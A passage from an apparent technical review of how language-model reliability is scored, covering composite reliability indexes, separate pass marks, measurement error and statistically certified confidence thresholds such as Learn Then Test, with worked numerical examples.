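Suppose someone adds an eleventh model with an ECE of 0.25, a realistic value given that Jawad and Caragea measured 0.263 for Qwen3 8B. Mistral-8x22B's calibration value rises from 0.50 to 1 − 0.031/0.25 = 0.88, and its composite score rises from 0.68 to 0.81. It moves into the top tier even though its answers and confidences haven't changed. Dropping weak models has the opposite effect. Without Falcon-7B and LLaMA-3-7B, the largest ECE is 0.044 and Mistral-8x22B's score falls to 0.61.

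The scaling also sets odd trade-offs between the parts. With the original ten models, a model can gain 0.1 on the calibration part by lowering its ECE by 0.0062, on the robustness part by retaining another 10% of its accuracy, or on the error-detection part by raising its AUROC by 0.05. The composite treats these three improvements as equally valuable, but most deployers would much rather have the extra accuracy than a drop in ECE from 0.031 to 0.025. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) makes the general point that putting two scores on a common scale from 0 to 1 doesn't make equal steps on them equally valuable.

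Other grading schemes also depend on the comparison group. *CreditAudit* (Song, An and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a model's accuracy varies when the system prompt (the standing instructions from the deployer) changes in harmless ways. It then assigns credit-style grades by quartile, from AAA for the steadiest quarter of models to BBB for the least steady. The standard deviations ranged from 0.63 to 2.63 percentage points. If every model became ten times steadier, a quarter of them would still get BBB.

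Comparing every model with the same reference would help. *AILuminate* (2025), a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, sets most of its five grades relative to a reference system, so testing a new model doesn't change the grades of the others. But measurement error still matters near any cut-off, and the benchmark's documentation warns that a result's error band can span several grades. Salla and colleagues similarly say that the difference between 0.75 and 0.76 isn't statistically meaningful. The published parts of Mistral-8x22B's score average 0.807, which is above the 0.8 cut-off by only 0.007, an even smaller difference.

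### Strong parts can hide a dangerous one

A model could have perfect calibration and perfect error detection on the original questions but keep only 40% of its accuracy when the questions are altered. If it answered 90% of the original questions correctly, it would answer only 36% of the altered ones correctly. Its composite score would be (1 + 0.4 + 1) / 3 = 0.80, which qualifies it for deployment with minimal supervision.

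Any weighted average can let gains in other parts of the score offset a loss in robustness. If robustness has a weight of one third, a loss of 0.3 in robustness lowers the average by 0.1, and a gain of just over 0.15 in each of the other two parts more than makes up for it. If robustness has a larger weight, the other parts must gain more to offset the same loss, but the larger weight doesn't rule this out. Lonkar proves that any weighted average can rank a system higher even though it is worse on a critical measure. The OECD handbook adds that people usually choose weights to express importance, but in a weighted average the weights set how much gain in one part makes up for a loss in another.

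The guesser that answers "B" to every question earns 1 for calibration, 1 for robustness and 0 for error detection. Its combined score of 0.67 qualifies it for use with human oversight. That score equals Kimi K2's published score and would tie for second place in the last column of the table.

A sensible model can also get a misleading score. The calibrated model in the example with 10,000 requests has an ECE of 0 and an AUROC of 0.81, and it keeps 89% of its original accuracy after rewording. Its composite score is (1 + 0.89 + 0.62) / 3 = 0.84, which is again in the top tier. Using it on reworded requests costs 7,600 if its confidence falls along with its accuracy, and 26,000 if its confidence stays the same. The score is 0.84 in both cases because Salla and colleagues measure calibration only on the original questions and base robustness only on accuracy.

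The score doesn't include the cost of errors either. If an error cost as much as 1,000 reviews instead of 20, every answer from the same model would need review. The model would still score 0.84, and the recommendation of "minimal supervision" would be badly wrong.

Some researchers keep the single number but change the formula so that a weak part counts for more. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) describes a family of averages that runs from the ordinary mean to the minimum. For the brittle model with parts 1, 0.4 and 1, the ordinary mean is 0.80, the geometric mean is 0.74, the harmonic mean is 0.67 and the minimum is 0.40. Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Libra-Leaderboard*, combine a safety score x and a capability score y by their distance from a perfect result:

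score = 1 − √(((1 − x)² + (1 − y)²) / 2)

A model that scores 1.0 on either calibration or robustness and 0.4 on the other gets a combined score of 0.58, compared with an ordinary average of 0.70. A model that scores 0.7 on both gets 0.70 by either method, so the formula gives a balanced model a higher score than an uneven one with the same average.

*Position* (2026) argues that the minimum is the right default where safety is critical, and that evaluators should at least state how they combine scores instead of averaging by habit. But changing how scores are combined doesn't fix problems in the scores themselves. The formula of Salla and colleagues always gives the worst-calibrated model in the study a calibration score of 0, even if its ECE is tiny. A geometric mean or a minimum would reduce that model's combined score to 0 as well.

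### A phishing score with a useless winner

Ganiuly and Smaiyl (2025), in *Trustworthiness Calibration Framework for Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models*, propose a composite for one specific job, spotting emails that try to trick people into giving up passwords or money. Their Trustworthiness Calibration Index subtracts three penalties from 1:

index = 1 − (0.5 × ECE + 0.2 × variation in F1 + 0.3 × (1 − label agreement))

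F1 measures accuracy by combining the share of flagged emails that are phishing with the share of phishing emails that the model flags. The variation term is the variance of F1 over five runs divided by the mean F1. Label agreement compares each email's label before and after a paraphrase.

The study tested GPT-4 with no examples in the prompt, LLaMA-3-8B with three, and DeBERTa, a much smaller model trained for the task. The emails came from five collections, including a new set of corporate messages. The study corrected the models' confidences with temperature scaling before computing expected calibration error (ECE). The paraphrases replaced words with synonyms and changed the punctuation.

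| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Variation in F1 | Label agreement | Published index | Recomputed index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 0.966 | 0.030 | 0.010 | 0.91 | 0.954 | 0.956 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 0.955 | 0.034 | 0.012 | 0.88 | 0.948 | 0.945 |
| DeBERTa | 0.938 | 0.043 | 0.016 | 0.84 | 0.937 | 0.927 |

The recomputed values keep the same order. Rounding can explain the difference for GPT-4 but not for the other two. Averaging over the five collections can't explain those differences either, because under this formula the average of the five indexes equals the index of the averages.

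The reported variation term can't be the variance specified in the formula. GPT-4's F1 averaged 0.961 over five runs, and F1 can't exceed 1, so its variance can't be as high as 0.010. The published figures look more like standard deviations. If so, the true variances are around 0.0001, and the consistency term has almost no effect on the index.

The weights are also misleading. Calibration has the largest weight, 0.5, but accounts for only 23% of the gap between GPT-4 and DeBERTa in the recomputed index. Label agreement, with a weight of 0.3, accounts for 73% because the models differ much more on it.

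If half the emails are phishing, a detector that labels every email "safe" with confidence 0.5 scores a perfect 1 on the index, ahead of GPT-4, while letting every phishing email through. It is right half the time, so its ECE is 0. Its F1 is 0 in every run, so there is no variation, and no paraphrase ever changes its label. It would also get a perfect score on the companion measure of how steady the index stays from one collection to another.

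Ganiuly and Smaiyl publish accuracy and F1 next to the index, and anyone who looked at those scores would reject this detector. They set no deployment tiers, but they suggest using small models to screen all emails and larger ones to check the risky cases. Accuracy, ECE and label agreement all put their three models in the same order, so a buyer who looked only at accuracy would have made the same choice. Their results therefore don't support their conclusion that reliability varies independently of accuracy.

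### What a composite is good for

The OECD handbook lists the main advantages of composite indicators: they summarise a complicated picture, are easier to interpret than many separate measures, and help communicate results to the public. These advantages apply to language models too, since few buyers will study 12 metrics for 15 models. Calculating a composite requires measuring its parts, so a popular one might also push developers to publish the calibration figures that Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found missing from developers' reports.

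Salla and colleagues also present evidence that their ranking is stable. They report that the top three and bottom three models kept their order with weights that favour calibration (0.5, 0.25 and 0.25) and with weights that favour robustness (0.2, 0.5 and 0.3). Leaving out one question set at a time changed the scores by less than 0.03 on average.

The published parts of the score mostly confirm this, but the test was easy to pass. Mistral-8x22B is best on all three parts, so it comes first with any weights. The bottom three models are in the same order on every part, so changing the weights can't reorder them. Only second and third place could change. They swap when calibration gets half the weight, but by a margin smaller than the rounding error.

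Tiers are less stable than ranks when the score's weights change. With the weights that favour robustness, Mistral-8x22B's score falls from 0.81 to 0.79 and it loses its top rating, while Mistral-7B's score rises from 0.58 to 0.60 and it is rated fit for use with oversight. Both models keep their places in the ranking.

A single ranking makes most sense when models that score high on one of its component tests also tend to score high on the others. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) shows this with a composite of three tests of when models refuse requests. One test's scores ran in the opposite direction from the other two, and 25 selected questions reproduced the full composite with a correlation of only 0.79. Reversing that test's scores raised the correlation to 0.96.

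The published calibration and robustness scores for the ten models of Salla and colleagues have a correlation of 0.97, so combining them into one number loses little information about the models' order. This correlation is hard to rely on as evidence that the two properties go together, because the table contains errors and the pool runs from weak old models to much stronger ones. Across Princeton's 15 agents, the correlation was only 0.30, so the ranking depends much more on the weights, and two models with the same composite score can have very different faults.

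A popular composite score also gives developers a reason to improve whichever part is easiest to improve. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many of a leaderboard's tasks a developer would have to train on to put a chosen model on top. On a suite of 24 tasks, the typical model needed 13 when the leaderboard averaged scores, and 22 when it averaged how often a model beat the others. In the Composite Reliability Score, calibration is the easiest part to improve, because a developer can correct the confidences without improving any answers. Ranking by wins would make this less rewarding, but it wouldn't work for deployment tiers, because a model's win rate depends on which models it is compared with.

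If different users need different things, they should be able to see and change the score's weights. *Dynaboard* (2021) lets them do this on an interactive leaderboard. *LLM Readiness Harness* (Maiorano, 2026) publishes three sets of weights, for deployers who care most about cost, risk or speed. With the speed weights, a system for sorting customer requests could break company policy every time and still score 0.83 if it were otherwise perfect. Maiorano therefore blocks the release of any version that breaks policy, however high its score.

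## Are separate pass marks better than one score?

Maiorano's block on policy violations is a pass mark, a required level on one measure that a good result on another can't offset. A deployer can set one for each property that matters, such as a minimum accuracy, a maximum ECE and a minimum share of accuracy kept when inputs are reworded. Separate pass marks work better than a composite score for deciding on deployment, as long as the test is large enough and the marks reflect how serious errors would be.

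If each part of the composite score has a pass mark of 0.8, the brittle model that scored 0.80 overall fails because it scored 0.4 on robustness. The developer can also see which part needs fixing.

The drawback is that a small difference can decide whether a model passes. If the mark is 80%, a model that retains 79% of its accuracy fails, even though it is almost the same as one that passes with 81%.

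### Measurement error near a mark

Suppose the accuracy floor is 0.90 and a model gets 184 of 200 test questions right, which is 0.92. The usual 95% interval for its true accuracy is

0.92 ± 1.96 × √(0.92 × 0.08 / 200) = 0.92 ± 0.038

The interval runs from about 0.88 to 0.96, so the model passes, but its true accuracy could be below the floor. A stricter rule would pass a model only if its whole interval is above the floor. The table gives the chance of passing under each rule.

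| True accuracy | 200 questions, score at least 0.90 | 200 questions, whole interval above 0.90 | 2,000 questions, whole interval above 0.90 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.88 | 23% | 1% | almost 0% |
| 0.92 | 88% | 26% | 90% |

With 200 questions, the stricter rule rejects the weak model but also rejects the good one about three times in four. Distinguishing them reliably requires a larger test.

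Using several marks makes a good model more likely to fail. If it has an 88% chance of passing each of five marks and the measurement errors are independent, it passes all five only 53% of the time. Retesting makes a pass more likely. The model with a true accuracy of 0.88 has a better than even chance of passing at least one of three tests with 200 fresh questions each, so the rules should limit the number of attempts.

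### A release process with five marks

Maiorano (2026), in *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate*, describes an automatic release process for a marketing assistant built from eight agents. Every change to the main version of the software triggers a test with five marks:

- The assistant completes at least 80% of tasks.
- It keeps track of the conversation in at least 90% of research tasks with several turns.
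- It passes at least 95% of safety tests.
- It cites evidence in at least 80% of the answers that need it.
- 95% of responses arrive within 15 seconds.

The process promotes a version that meets all five marks and rolls back a version if any measure is below 70% of its mark. It holds a version with a smaller shortfall so that engineers can examine it. The 70% threshold is lenient for safety, because a version that failed 30% of its safety tests would be held rather than rolled back.

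Over four weeks, the process promoted 36 of 38 test runs, rolled back two and held none. Both rollbacks happened because the assistant cited evidence in only 50% of the answers that needed it. In those runs it completed every task, never lost track of the conversation and passed 97% of the safety tests. These four results average 87%, so both versions would have been released under a composite score with a cut-off of 80%.

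The safety results were close to the pass mark throughout. In the runs with 59 test scenarios, a safety score of 97% can only mean one or two failures. One more failure would have lowered the score below 95% and put the release on hold.

None of the five marks measures calibration or compares accuracy before and after rewording. The paper includes a "human calibration study", but this compares the process's verdicts on 60 cases with those of human evaluators and a language model.

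Maiorano's earlier system, the LLM Readiness Harness, has the same gap. It requires a confidence from 0 to 1 with each decision about where to send a customer's request, but doesn't use that number in its score or release checks. Since it already records confidence, adding a pass mark for calibration would take little work.

The harness rejected all four of the deliberately worsened versions that Maiorano tested. The mildest change lowered policy compliance from 93.3% to 91.5%. Those rates are consistent with 4 violations in 60 requests before the change and 5 in 59 after it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

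### Eight criteria for predicting kidney disease

In *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*, Eniolade (2026) applied a longer checklist to five models that predict chronic kidney disease. These are conventional classifiers, such as logistic regression and random forests, not language models. Eniolade trained them using records of 400 patients from a hospital in Vellore, India, 62.5% of whom had the disease.

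On 61 Indian patients held back for testing, every model had an AUROC of 1.00. After Eniolade corrected the confidences where this helped, ECE was at most 0.022. Eniolade then applied the models to 97 patients from a Boston hospital, 23.7% of whom had the disease. The Boston records lacked 7 of the 24 inputs, so Eniolade filled these in with typical values from the Indian data.

Each model also produced a set of possible diagnoses for every patient (ill, healthy, both or neither). The aim was for 90% of these sets to contain the correct diagnosis. A pass on a criterion earned 2 points, a near miss 1 and a failure 0, for a maximum score of 16.

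| Criterion | Pass mark | Results in Boston | Models that failed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Discrimination | AUROC at least 0.85 | 0.48–0.58 | All five |
| Calibration | ECE at most 0.10 | 0.68–0.76 | All five |
| Stable calibration | ECE changes by at most 0.05 between hospitals | 0.67–0.75 | All five |
| Right diagnosis in the set | At least 90% of patients | 21–25% | All five |
| Stable sets | That share changes by at most 5 points between hospitals | 57–76 points | All five |
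| Single diagnosis | At least 70% of patients | 47–100% | XGBoost only |
| Equal calibration across groups | ECE differs by less than 0.05 | 0.15–0.21 | All five |
| Transparency | Public code | Automatic pass | None |

XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, scored 2 points, and the other four models scored 4. One passage in the paper suggests that those four passed the single-diagnosis criterion only on the Indian data, but their published rates for Boston are also above the pass mark.

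The single-diagnosis criterion rewarded overconfidence. The logistic regression model gave every Boston patient a single diagnosis and was right for 23.7% of them, exactly the share who had the disease. Its ECE was 0.761. A model that predicted disease for every patient with complete confidence would have the same accuracy and an ECE of 0.763. Two of the logistic regression model's four points therefore came from being certain about every patient, and the other two came from the public code. Eniolade accepts that the share of single diagnoses means little unless we also know how many are right.

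Adding up points also has the same problem as averaging. A model could fail on discrimination, pass everything else and score 14 out of 16. Eniolade doesn't set a passing total, and a deployer who used this checklist should reject any model that fails an essential criterion.

The small sample doesn't undermine the main conclusion, because the models missed most marks by a wide margin. Even the lowest ECE, 0.680, has an interval of 0.594 to 0.777. But 97 patients were too few to decide a close case. On a sample this small, a perfectly calibrated model with confidences spread evenly over ten groups would have a measured ECE of about 0.10, which is the pass mark, so it would fail about half the time. Eniolade suggests adding a measure of statistical uncertainty to each criterion.

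The move to Boston was also an unusually harsh test, which Eniolade presents as a stress test rather than a formal validation. The models ranked Boston patients no better than chance. This is surprising because Eniolade derived the Boston diagnoses from a formula based on creatinine levels in the blood, and creatinine was also one of the models' inputs. So some of the failure may come from how the data were converted.

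### Whether to answer, and whether the answer is right

A single pass mark can be misleading if a system can meet it by always answering or always declining. Shen and Kejriwal addressed this in 2023 by separating two kinds of risk. Decision risk is the risk that the system declines a question that has a right answer or answers one that has none. Composite risk also depends on whether the answer is right.

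To test decision risk, they altered multiple-choice items by deleting the question, swapping it for an unrelated one, or removing the correct answer. They then trained a small classifier to decide when RoBERTa, an older language model, should answer. Trained on items with deleted questions, the classifier made the right decision 97% to 100% of the time on new items of that kind, but only 50% to 51% of the time on the other two kinds, which is no better than guessing. Trained on items with swapped questions, it was right 79% to 94% of the time on that kind and 62% to 77% on the others. A high score for recognising unanswerable questions may therefore apply only to the kind used in training.

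For composite risk, they reported two rates:

sensitivity = right answers given / all answers that would be right

specificity = wrong answers withheld / all answers that would be wrong

If a system decides at random whether to answer, its two rates add up to about 1. With RoBERTa, the classifier trained on swapped questions reached 0.93 and 0.58 on one question set, a sum of 1.51. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, the sums on the four question sets were only 0.99 to 1.03, although Shen and Kejriwal concluded that the classifier transferred reasonably well. On one set, it let through 95% of the right answers and 95% of the wrong ones. It would have met a pass mark for sensitivity alone, so a deployer needs a pass mark for each rate.

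### Varying two marks together

Instead of fixing one pair of marks, Woo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration-Constrained Diagnostics for Evaluating LLM Self-Evaluation*, test a model against many pairs. They divide the questions into categories, such as algebra and geometry, and calculate two values for each:

accuracy = questions on which the model chose the right option / all questions in the category

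calibration error = |mean confidence − accuracy|

A category qualifies if its accuracy is at least γ and its calibration error is at most τ. Woo and colleagues count the qualifying categories for each combination of γ and τ. The plotted counts form a surface that shows how quickly categories stop qualifying as the pass marks get stricter. A small measurement error shifts this surface slightly rather than reversing a pass-or-fail decision.

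They summarise the surface by the volume under it, but this again lets a good result on one measure offset a poor result on the other. A category with accuracy a and calibration error e qualifies for every γ up to a and every τ from e to 1, so it adds a × (1 − e) to the volume. A category with accuracy 0.9 and error 0.4 therefore adds 0.54, the same as one with accuracy 0.6 and error 0.1.

A stricter version counts only combinations where γ is greater than τ + 0.5. A category then adds nothing unless its accuracy exceeds its calibration error by more than 0.5, so both of these examples add zero.

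The researchers tested 13 models: eleven open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and Claude 3.5 Haiku. The questions came from four datasets, two on mathematics, one on common misconceptions and one on common sense. Each model wrote two solutions to a problem, chose the better one and stated its confidence in the choice. A choice counted as right if it matched the majority vote of three other language models.

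Across 17,420 choices, confidence in right and wrong choices differed by an average of only 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1. In 21 of the 52 combinations of model and dataset, confidence was higher for wrong choices. An acceptance threshold based on this confidence would catch few errors.

The setup probably makes the models look worse than they are. OpenThinker2-7B solved 95% of the problems in one mathematics set, so both of its solutions were probably right in most cases. The judges still had to pick one, and OpenThinker2-7B agreed with them only 65% of the time. Keeping only unanimous votes removed some of these arbitrary cases but raised the difference in confidence only to 0.008.

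Woo and colleagues emphasise that their diagnostic can reverse a ranking by ECE. JiuZhang3.0-7B had a lower ECE than Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (0.199 against 0.260) but also a much lower strict score (0.019 against 0.209). Accuracy explains most of this reversal. JiuZhang agreed with the judges about 52% of the time, barely better than chance, and a category with that accuracy adds to the strict score only if its calibration error is below 0.02. An accuracy floor would have excluded the model without a surface.

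The diagnostic also doesn't test whether confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones, so a model that gives every answer the same confidence can qualify. Categories in two of the datasets average only 24 questions, which gives a standard error of about 0.10 for accuracy. The strict score depends heavily on the judges. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct was ahead of s1.1-7B by 0.209 to 0.142 with all votes included, but s1.1-7B was ahead by 0.996 to 0.597 with only unanimous votes. The surface is therefore more useful for finding weak categories than for ranking models.

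### Choosing a mark from risk tolerance

Maiorano set the pass mark for completed tasks at 80% because early versions reached 92% to 95%, which left some margin. A mark based on earlier results detects when a system gets much worse, but it doesn't show whether the system was good enough to begin with.

In *How to Choose a Threshold for an Evaluation Metric*, Sarmah, Li and colleagues (2024) start from the harm instead. They work at the investment company BlackRock, and their five-step procedure draws on how financial firms manage the risks of their models.

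1. Describe the use and list what could go wrong, including legal, financial and reputational harm.
2. Find out how much of this risk the people responsible will accept, for instance by asking them to choose between hypothetical trade-offs.
3. Turn the answer into an error rate, such as at most 5% hallucinated answers (answers that the source material doesn't support).
4. Collect realistic examples and label each one as hallucinated or not.
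5. Calculate the threshold on some of the examples, check it on the rest, and repeat with different splits.

They leave the details of the second step to future work. They demonstrate the later steps with 7,703 labelled answers and three programs that use GPT-4o mini to score how well an answer follows from its source. With one program and one way of calculating the minimum score, the minimum was 0.75 at a confidence level of 80%, 0.50 at 90%, 0.33 at 95%, and zero at 97.5%, which accepts every answer.

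Sarmah and colleagues blame the zeros on scores that poorly separate good answers from bad ones. But the confidence level also works against a cautious user. In this calculation, it is the share of sound answers that the system must accept, so raising it lowers the threshold and lets through more hallucinations. A bank that asked for 99% would get no protection.

They also suggest limiting the share of hallucinated answers that pass, which does become stricter as tolerance falls. This limit differs from a risk budget, which caps the error rate among the answers the system acts on alone, because that rate also depends on how many answers are hallucinated. Suppose a threshold lets through 5% of hallucinated answers and half of the sound ones. If 100 of 1,000 answers are hallucinated, the system accepts 5 of them and 450 sound answers, for an error rate of about 1%. If 500 are hallucinated,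 it accepts 25 of them and 250 sound answers, and the error rate rises to about 9%.

The deployer should therefore apply the limit directly to the accepted answers. Using the relative cost of errors and reviews to set it, as with the acceptance threshold, can reduce the guesswork about attitudes to risk.

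## Can a confidence threshold guarantee a low error rate?

A deployer who sets a risk budget must still find an acceptance threshold that keeps the system within it. A test on fresh labelled cases can justify a threshold, which a low ECE alone cannot, provided that those cases resemble the requests the system will handle.

### What exact calibration would give

Messoudi and Mansar (2026), in *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models*, use a simple identity to show what calibration contributes. Let the stated risk of an answer be 1 minus its confidence, and let its true risk be how often answers with that confidence are wrong. Then, among the accepted answers,

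error rate = mean stated risk + mean (true risk − stated risk)

This is the mean true risk, with the stated risk added and subtracted. If calibration is exact, the second term is zero. A system that accepts only answers with a stated risk below 5% then has an error rate below 5%, so a confidence threshold of 0.95 would be enough.

Real models have some calibration error, and ECE averages it over all answers, including the deferred ones. Suppose a system accepts 100 of 1,000 answers. The model assigns each of those 100 a 2% risk of error, but 32 are wrong, and it is perfectly calibrated on the other 900. Its ECE is only 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.03, even though the error rate on accepted answers is 32%. In general, calibration error can raise that rate above the stated limit by as much as the ECE divided by coverage, here 0.03 / 0.1 = 0.30. A low ECE is therefore the weakest guarantee for systems that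 accept few answers.

If a deployer ignores the stated risks and picks the most lenient threshold at which the error rate in a labelled sample is within the budget, that threshold may look safe partly by luck. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) constructed an exact example with 25 labelled cases and a 20% budget in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*. Their version of the rule adds one imaginary error as a safety margin, but the error rate among accepted answers, averaged over all possible samples, is still 20.8%.

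### Testing thresholds in a fixed order

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, treat the choice of a threshold as a series of statistical tests. The deployer first chooses a risk budget α and an acceptable chance δ of certifying a threshold that breaks it. For the most common version of the method, the steps are:

1. Fix the model and list candidate thresholds from strictest to most lenient, without looking at the labelled cases used in the next steps.
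2. Collect fresh labelled cases that represent the system's traffic.
3. At the first threshold, count the accepted cases n and the errors k among them.
4. Compute the p-value, which is the chance of seeing k or fewer errors if the true error rate were exactly α:

   p = Σ C(n, i) × α^i × (1 − α)^(n − i), summed over i from 0 to k

5. If p is at most δ, certify the threshold and move to the next one. Otherwise stop.
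6. Use the most lenient certified threshold. If the first one failed, don't let the system act alone.

Here is a made-up example with 500 labelled cases, a 5% budget and a 10% chance of wrong certification.

| Threshold | Accepted | Errors | Observed error rate | p-value | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.99 | 60 | 0 | 0% | 0.046 | Certified |
| 0.97 | 120 | 2 | 1.7% | 0.057 | Certified |
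| 0.95 | 200 | 5 | 2.5% | 0.062 | Certified |
| 0.90 | 300 | 12 | 4.0% | 0.261 | Failed, so stop |
| 0.80 | – | – | – | – | Not tested |

The deployer sets the confidence threshold at 0.95 and accepts about 40% of cases. At 0.90, the observed error rate is also below 5%, but a system with a true error rate of 5% would have an observed rate this low or lower about a quarter of the time.

Testing many thresholds normally requires a stricter standard for each, because every extra test is another chance for an unsafe threshold to pass by luck. The fixed order makes the stricter standard unnecessary, because the deployer can certify an unsafe threshold only if the first unsafe one on the list passes, and the probability of that is at most δ.

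The guarantee doesn't depend on calibration. The method uses only the order of the confidences, so if a model's confidences were all halved, halving the thresholds would accept the same cases. Discrimination matters much more, because without it a strict threshold removes no more errors than deferring cases at random.

### The smallest sample that can pass

To certify that the error rate is below 5%, with at most a 10% chance of certifying wrongly, a deployer needs at least 45 accepted cases with no errors. If the true error rate were 5%, the chance of seeing no errors would be 0.95^45 = 0.099 in 45 cases and 0.95^44 = 0.105 in 44. A deployer who finds one error needs 77 accepted cases in total, and one who finds two needs 105.

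These minimums are enough only for a system that makes almost no errors. The calibrated model in the example with 10,000 requests accepts 80% of them and gets 3% of those wrong, so it meets a 5% error budget. But it would pass only about three times in ten with 100 labelled requests, and about three times in four with 500.

A weakness of the fixed order is that one wrong answer among the few most confident cases can end the procedure with nothing certified, as *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) points out in a study of medical questions. Suppose the strictest threshold accepts 50 cases, one of them wrong. The p-value is 0.28, so the deployer stops, even if a later threshold would accept 300 cases with only 5 errors.

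The alternative in that study is to test every threshold on a grid and divide δ among them. With 20 thresholds, each p-value must be at most 0.10 / 20 = 0.005. The later threshold passes with a p-value of 0.002, but a threshold with no errors now needs 104 accepted cases to pass instead of 45. Messoudi and Mansar kept the fixed order but skipped thresholds that accepted too few cases to pass even with no errors.

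### What δ refers to

The 10% chance of wrong certification comes from the random choice of labelled examples. If many companies followed the procedure, each with its own sample, at most 10% of them would certify a threshold whose true error rate exceeds the budget. A company can't tell from its certificate whether it is one of them. In one image test, Angelopoulos and colleagues found that a variant of the method exceeded its limits in 10% of repeats, exactly the rate they had allowed, so a deployer can't count on the actual rate being lower than the stated one.

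Some methods guarantee only that the error rate stays within the budget on average over many possible samples. Wang and colleagues' method is of this type. It starts from a threshold with a certified safety margin and then relaxes it slightly. A company that sets its threshold once has more use for a guarantee about that particular threshold. More automation might be a reason to accept the weaker guarantee, but in this study that guarantee usually allowed less. Learn Then Test, which gives the stronger guarantee, accepted more answers in 51 of the 60 main comparisons, although the methods didn't all use the same number of labels.

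### A test on System One models

Messoudi and Mansar tested these ideas on System One models, also called typed decision models. These models take a question with a fixed set of possible answers and return a probability for each answer instead of writing text. TypeSafe AI announced the first one, Jev, in September 2026, according to AI Engineer's *Jev CEO*. *TypedBench* (2026) describes calibrated probabilities as the models' main appeal, because other software can compare these probabilities directly with a threshold.

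An early evaluation of Jev, *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026), covers 37 public datasets. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) reports from that evaluation that Jev's probabilities were well calibrated when it chose among options, but that its yes-or-no probabilities needed threshold tuning. On a set of contract clauses, tuning raised F1 from 0.50 to 0.75.

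They used six datasets:

- WildGuardMix and Aegis, where the system must recognise harmful prompts.
- S-Labs, where it must recognise prompt injection.
- ATBench, where it must recognise unsafe behaviour in records of what an agent did.
- SciDocs and StackOverflow, where it must decide which documents are relevant to a query.

In this scenario no one is available to review uncertain cases, so when the system is unsure it takes the cautious action of blocking the input or keeping the document. It acts on its own judgement when it lets an input through or discards a document. The error rate is the share of inputs let through that are harmful, or of discarded documents that are relevant. Usefulness is the share of all harmless inputs that the system lets through, or of all irrelevant documents that it discards.

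The study compared four commercial System One models (Jev, GPT-6-Luna, Span-01 and Solar-Decide) with a small open one, Kev-0.8B, which it tested both as released and after fine-tuning on about 10,000 examples. It also included a specialised moderation model, a commercial document ranker and a simple classifier that Messoudi and Mansar trained separately for each dataset. This made 47 combinations of system and dataset.

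For each combination, they tried six risk budgets, from 5% to 50%, and three ways of choosing the threshold. The naive rule is to act when the model's stated risk is below the budget. The empirical rule picks the most useful threshold whose observed error rate on the labelled sample is within the budget. The third is Learn Then Test with δ = 0.10. The labelled samples had 250 to 1,051 cases. They used separate test sets of about the same size to check whether each threshold kept the error rate within its budget.

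| Rule | Settings with a measurable error rate | Over budget | Mean excess (points) | Largest excess (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Naive | 250 | 105 (42.0%) | 7.09 | 73.26 |
| Empirical | 209 | 108 (51.7%) | 1.17 | 8.57 |
| Learn Then Test | 153 | 12 (7.8%) | 0.10 | 3.47 |

The two simple rules exceeded the error budget in roughly half of the settings. The empirical rule tends to stop right at the edge of the budget, so the test result is about as likely to land above it as below, and most of the misses are small. The naive rule misses by as much as the model is miscalibrated, which can be a very large amount.

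The totals make the simple rules look better than they are because they include budgets of 40% and 50%. On WildGuardMix, 44.4% of the test prompts were harmful, so a system could let all of them through and still meet a 50% budget. With budgets of 20% or less, the naive rule failed in 56% of settings, the empirical rule in 64% and Learn Then Test in 6%.

The 7.8% figure leaves out refusals, which count as successes under the 10% guarantee, so it isn't a direct check of that guarantee. Including refusals, the rate is 12 out of 282, or about 4%. Some of the 12 may be false alarms, because a threshold with a true error rate just under the budget can exceed it on a finite test set. Brom and Weigang (2026) ran a more direct check on unchanged data in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*. Thresholds chosen from the observed error rate violated their guarantee in 147 of 190 evaluations, and those from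 Learn Then Test in none.

### One model, six levels of calibration

Jev's ECE ranged from 0.034 on WildGuardMix to 0.290 on SciDocs. The table gives its results for a 15% budget.

| Dataset | ECE | Naive: error rate | Naive: usefulness | Learn Then Test: error rate | Learn Then Test: usefulness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WildGuardMix | 0.034 | 3.3% | 68.7% | 12.8% | 96.8% |
| ATBench | 0.076 | 33.3% | 3.1% | Refused | Refused |
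| StackOverflow | 0.099 | 8.1% | 25.1% | 16.6% | 44.3% |
| Aegis | 0.183 | 20.8% | 83.8% | 11.7% | 67.0% |
| S-Labs | 0.185 | 11.2% | 86.1% | 10.2% | 79.0% |
| SciDocs | 0.290 | 22.8% | 90.9% | 13.7% | 76.8% |

The same naive threshold was too strict for WildGuardMix and too lenient for SciDocs. On WildGuardMix, the threshold chosen by Learn Then Test let through far more harmless prompts than the naive one and still met the error budget, so a guarantee can make a system more useful as well as safer. A tested threshold worked on SciDocs because Jev separated relevant from irrelevant documents well (AUROC 0.917), even though it was poorly calibrated.

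ECE was a poor guide to whether the naive rule would work. On ATBench, the rule had a very high error rate despite a low ECE, although that rate is based on only about six accepted cases. On S-Labs, ECE was more than twice as high, yet the rule stayed within the budget. Across all systems, Learn Then Test exceeded the 15% budget only in the StackOverflow result, and the excess was well within sampling error.

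Low ECE didn't make a certificate more likely either. On StackOverflow, fine-tuning raised Kev's ECE from 0.051 to 0.160, but it also raised its AUROC from 0.60 to 0.81, and only the fine-tuned version got a certificate at 15%.

### What the guarantee cost

One drawback of the guarantee is that Learn Then Test sometimes can't certify any threshold. With a 5% budget, it certified one for only 10 of the 47 combinations, compared with 24 at 15% and 36 at 50%.

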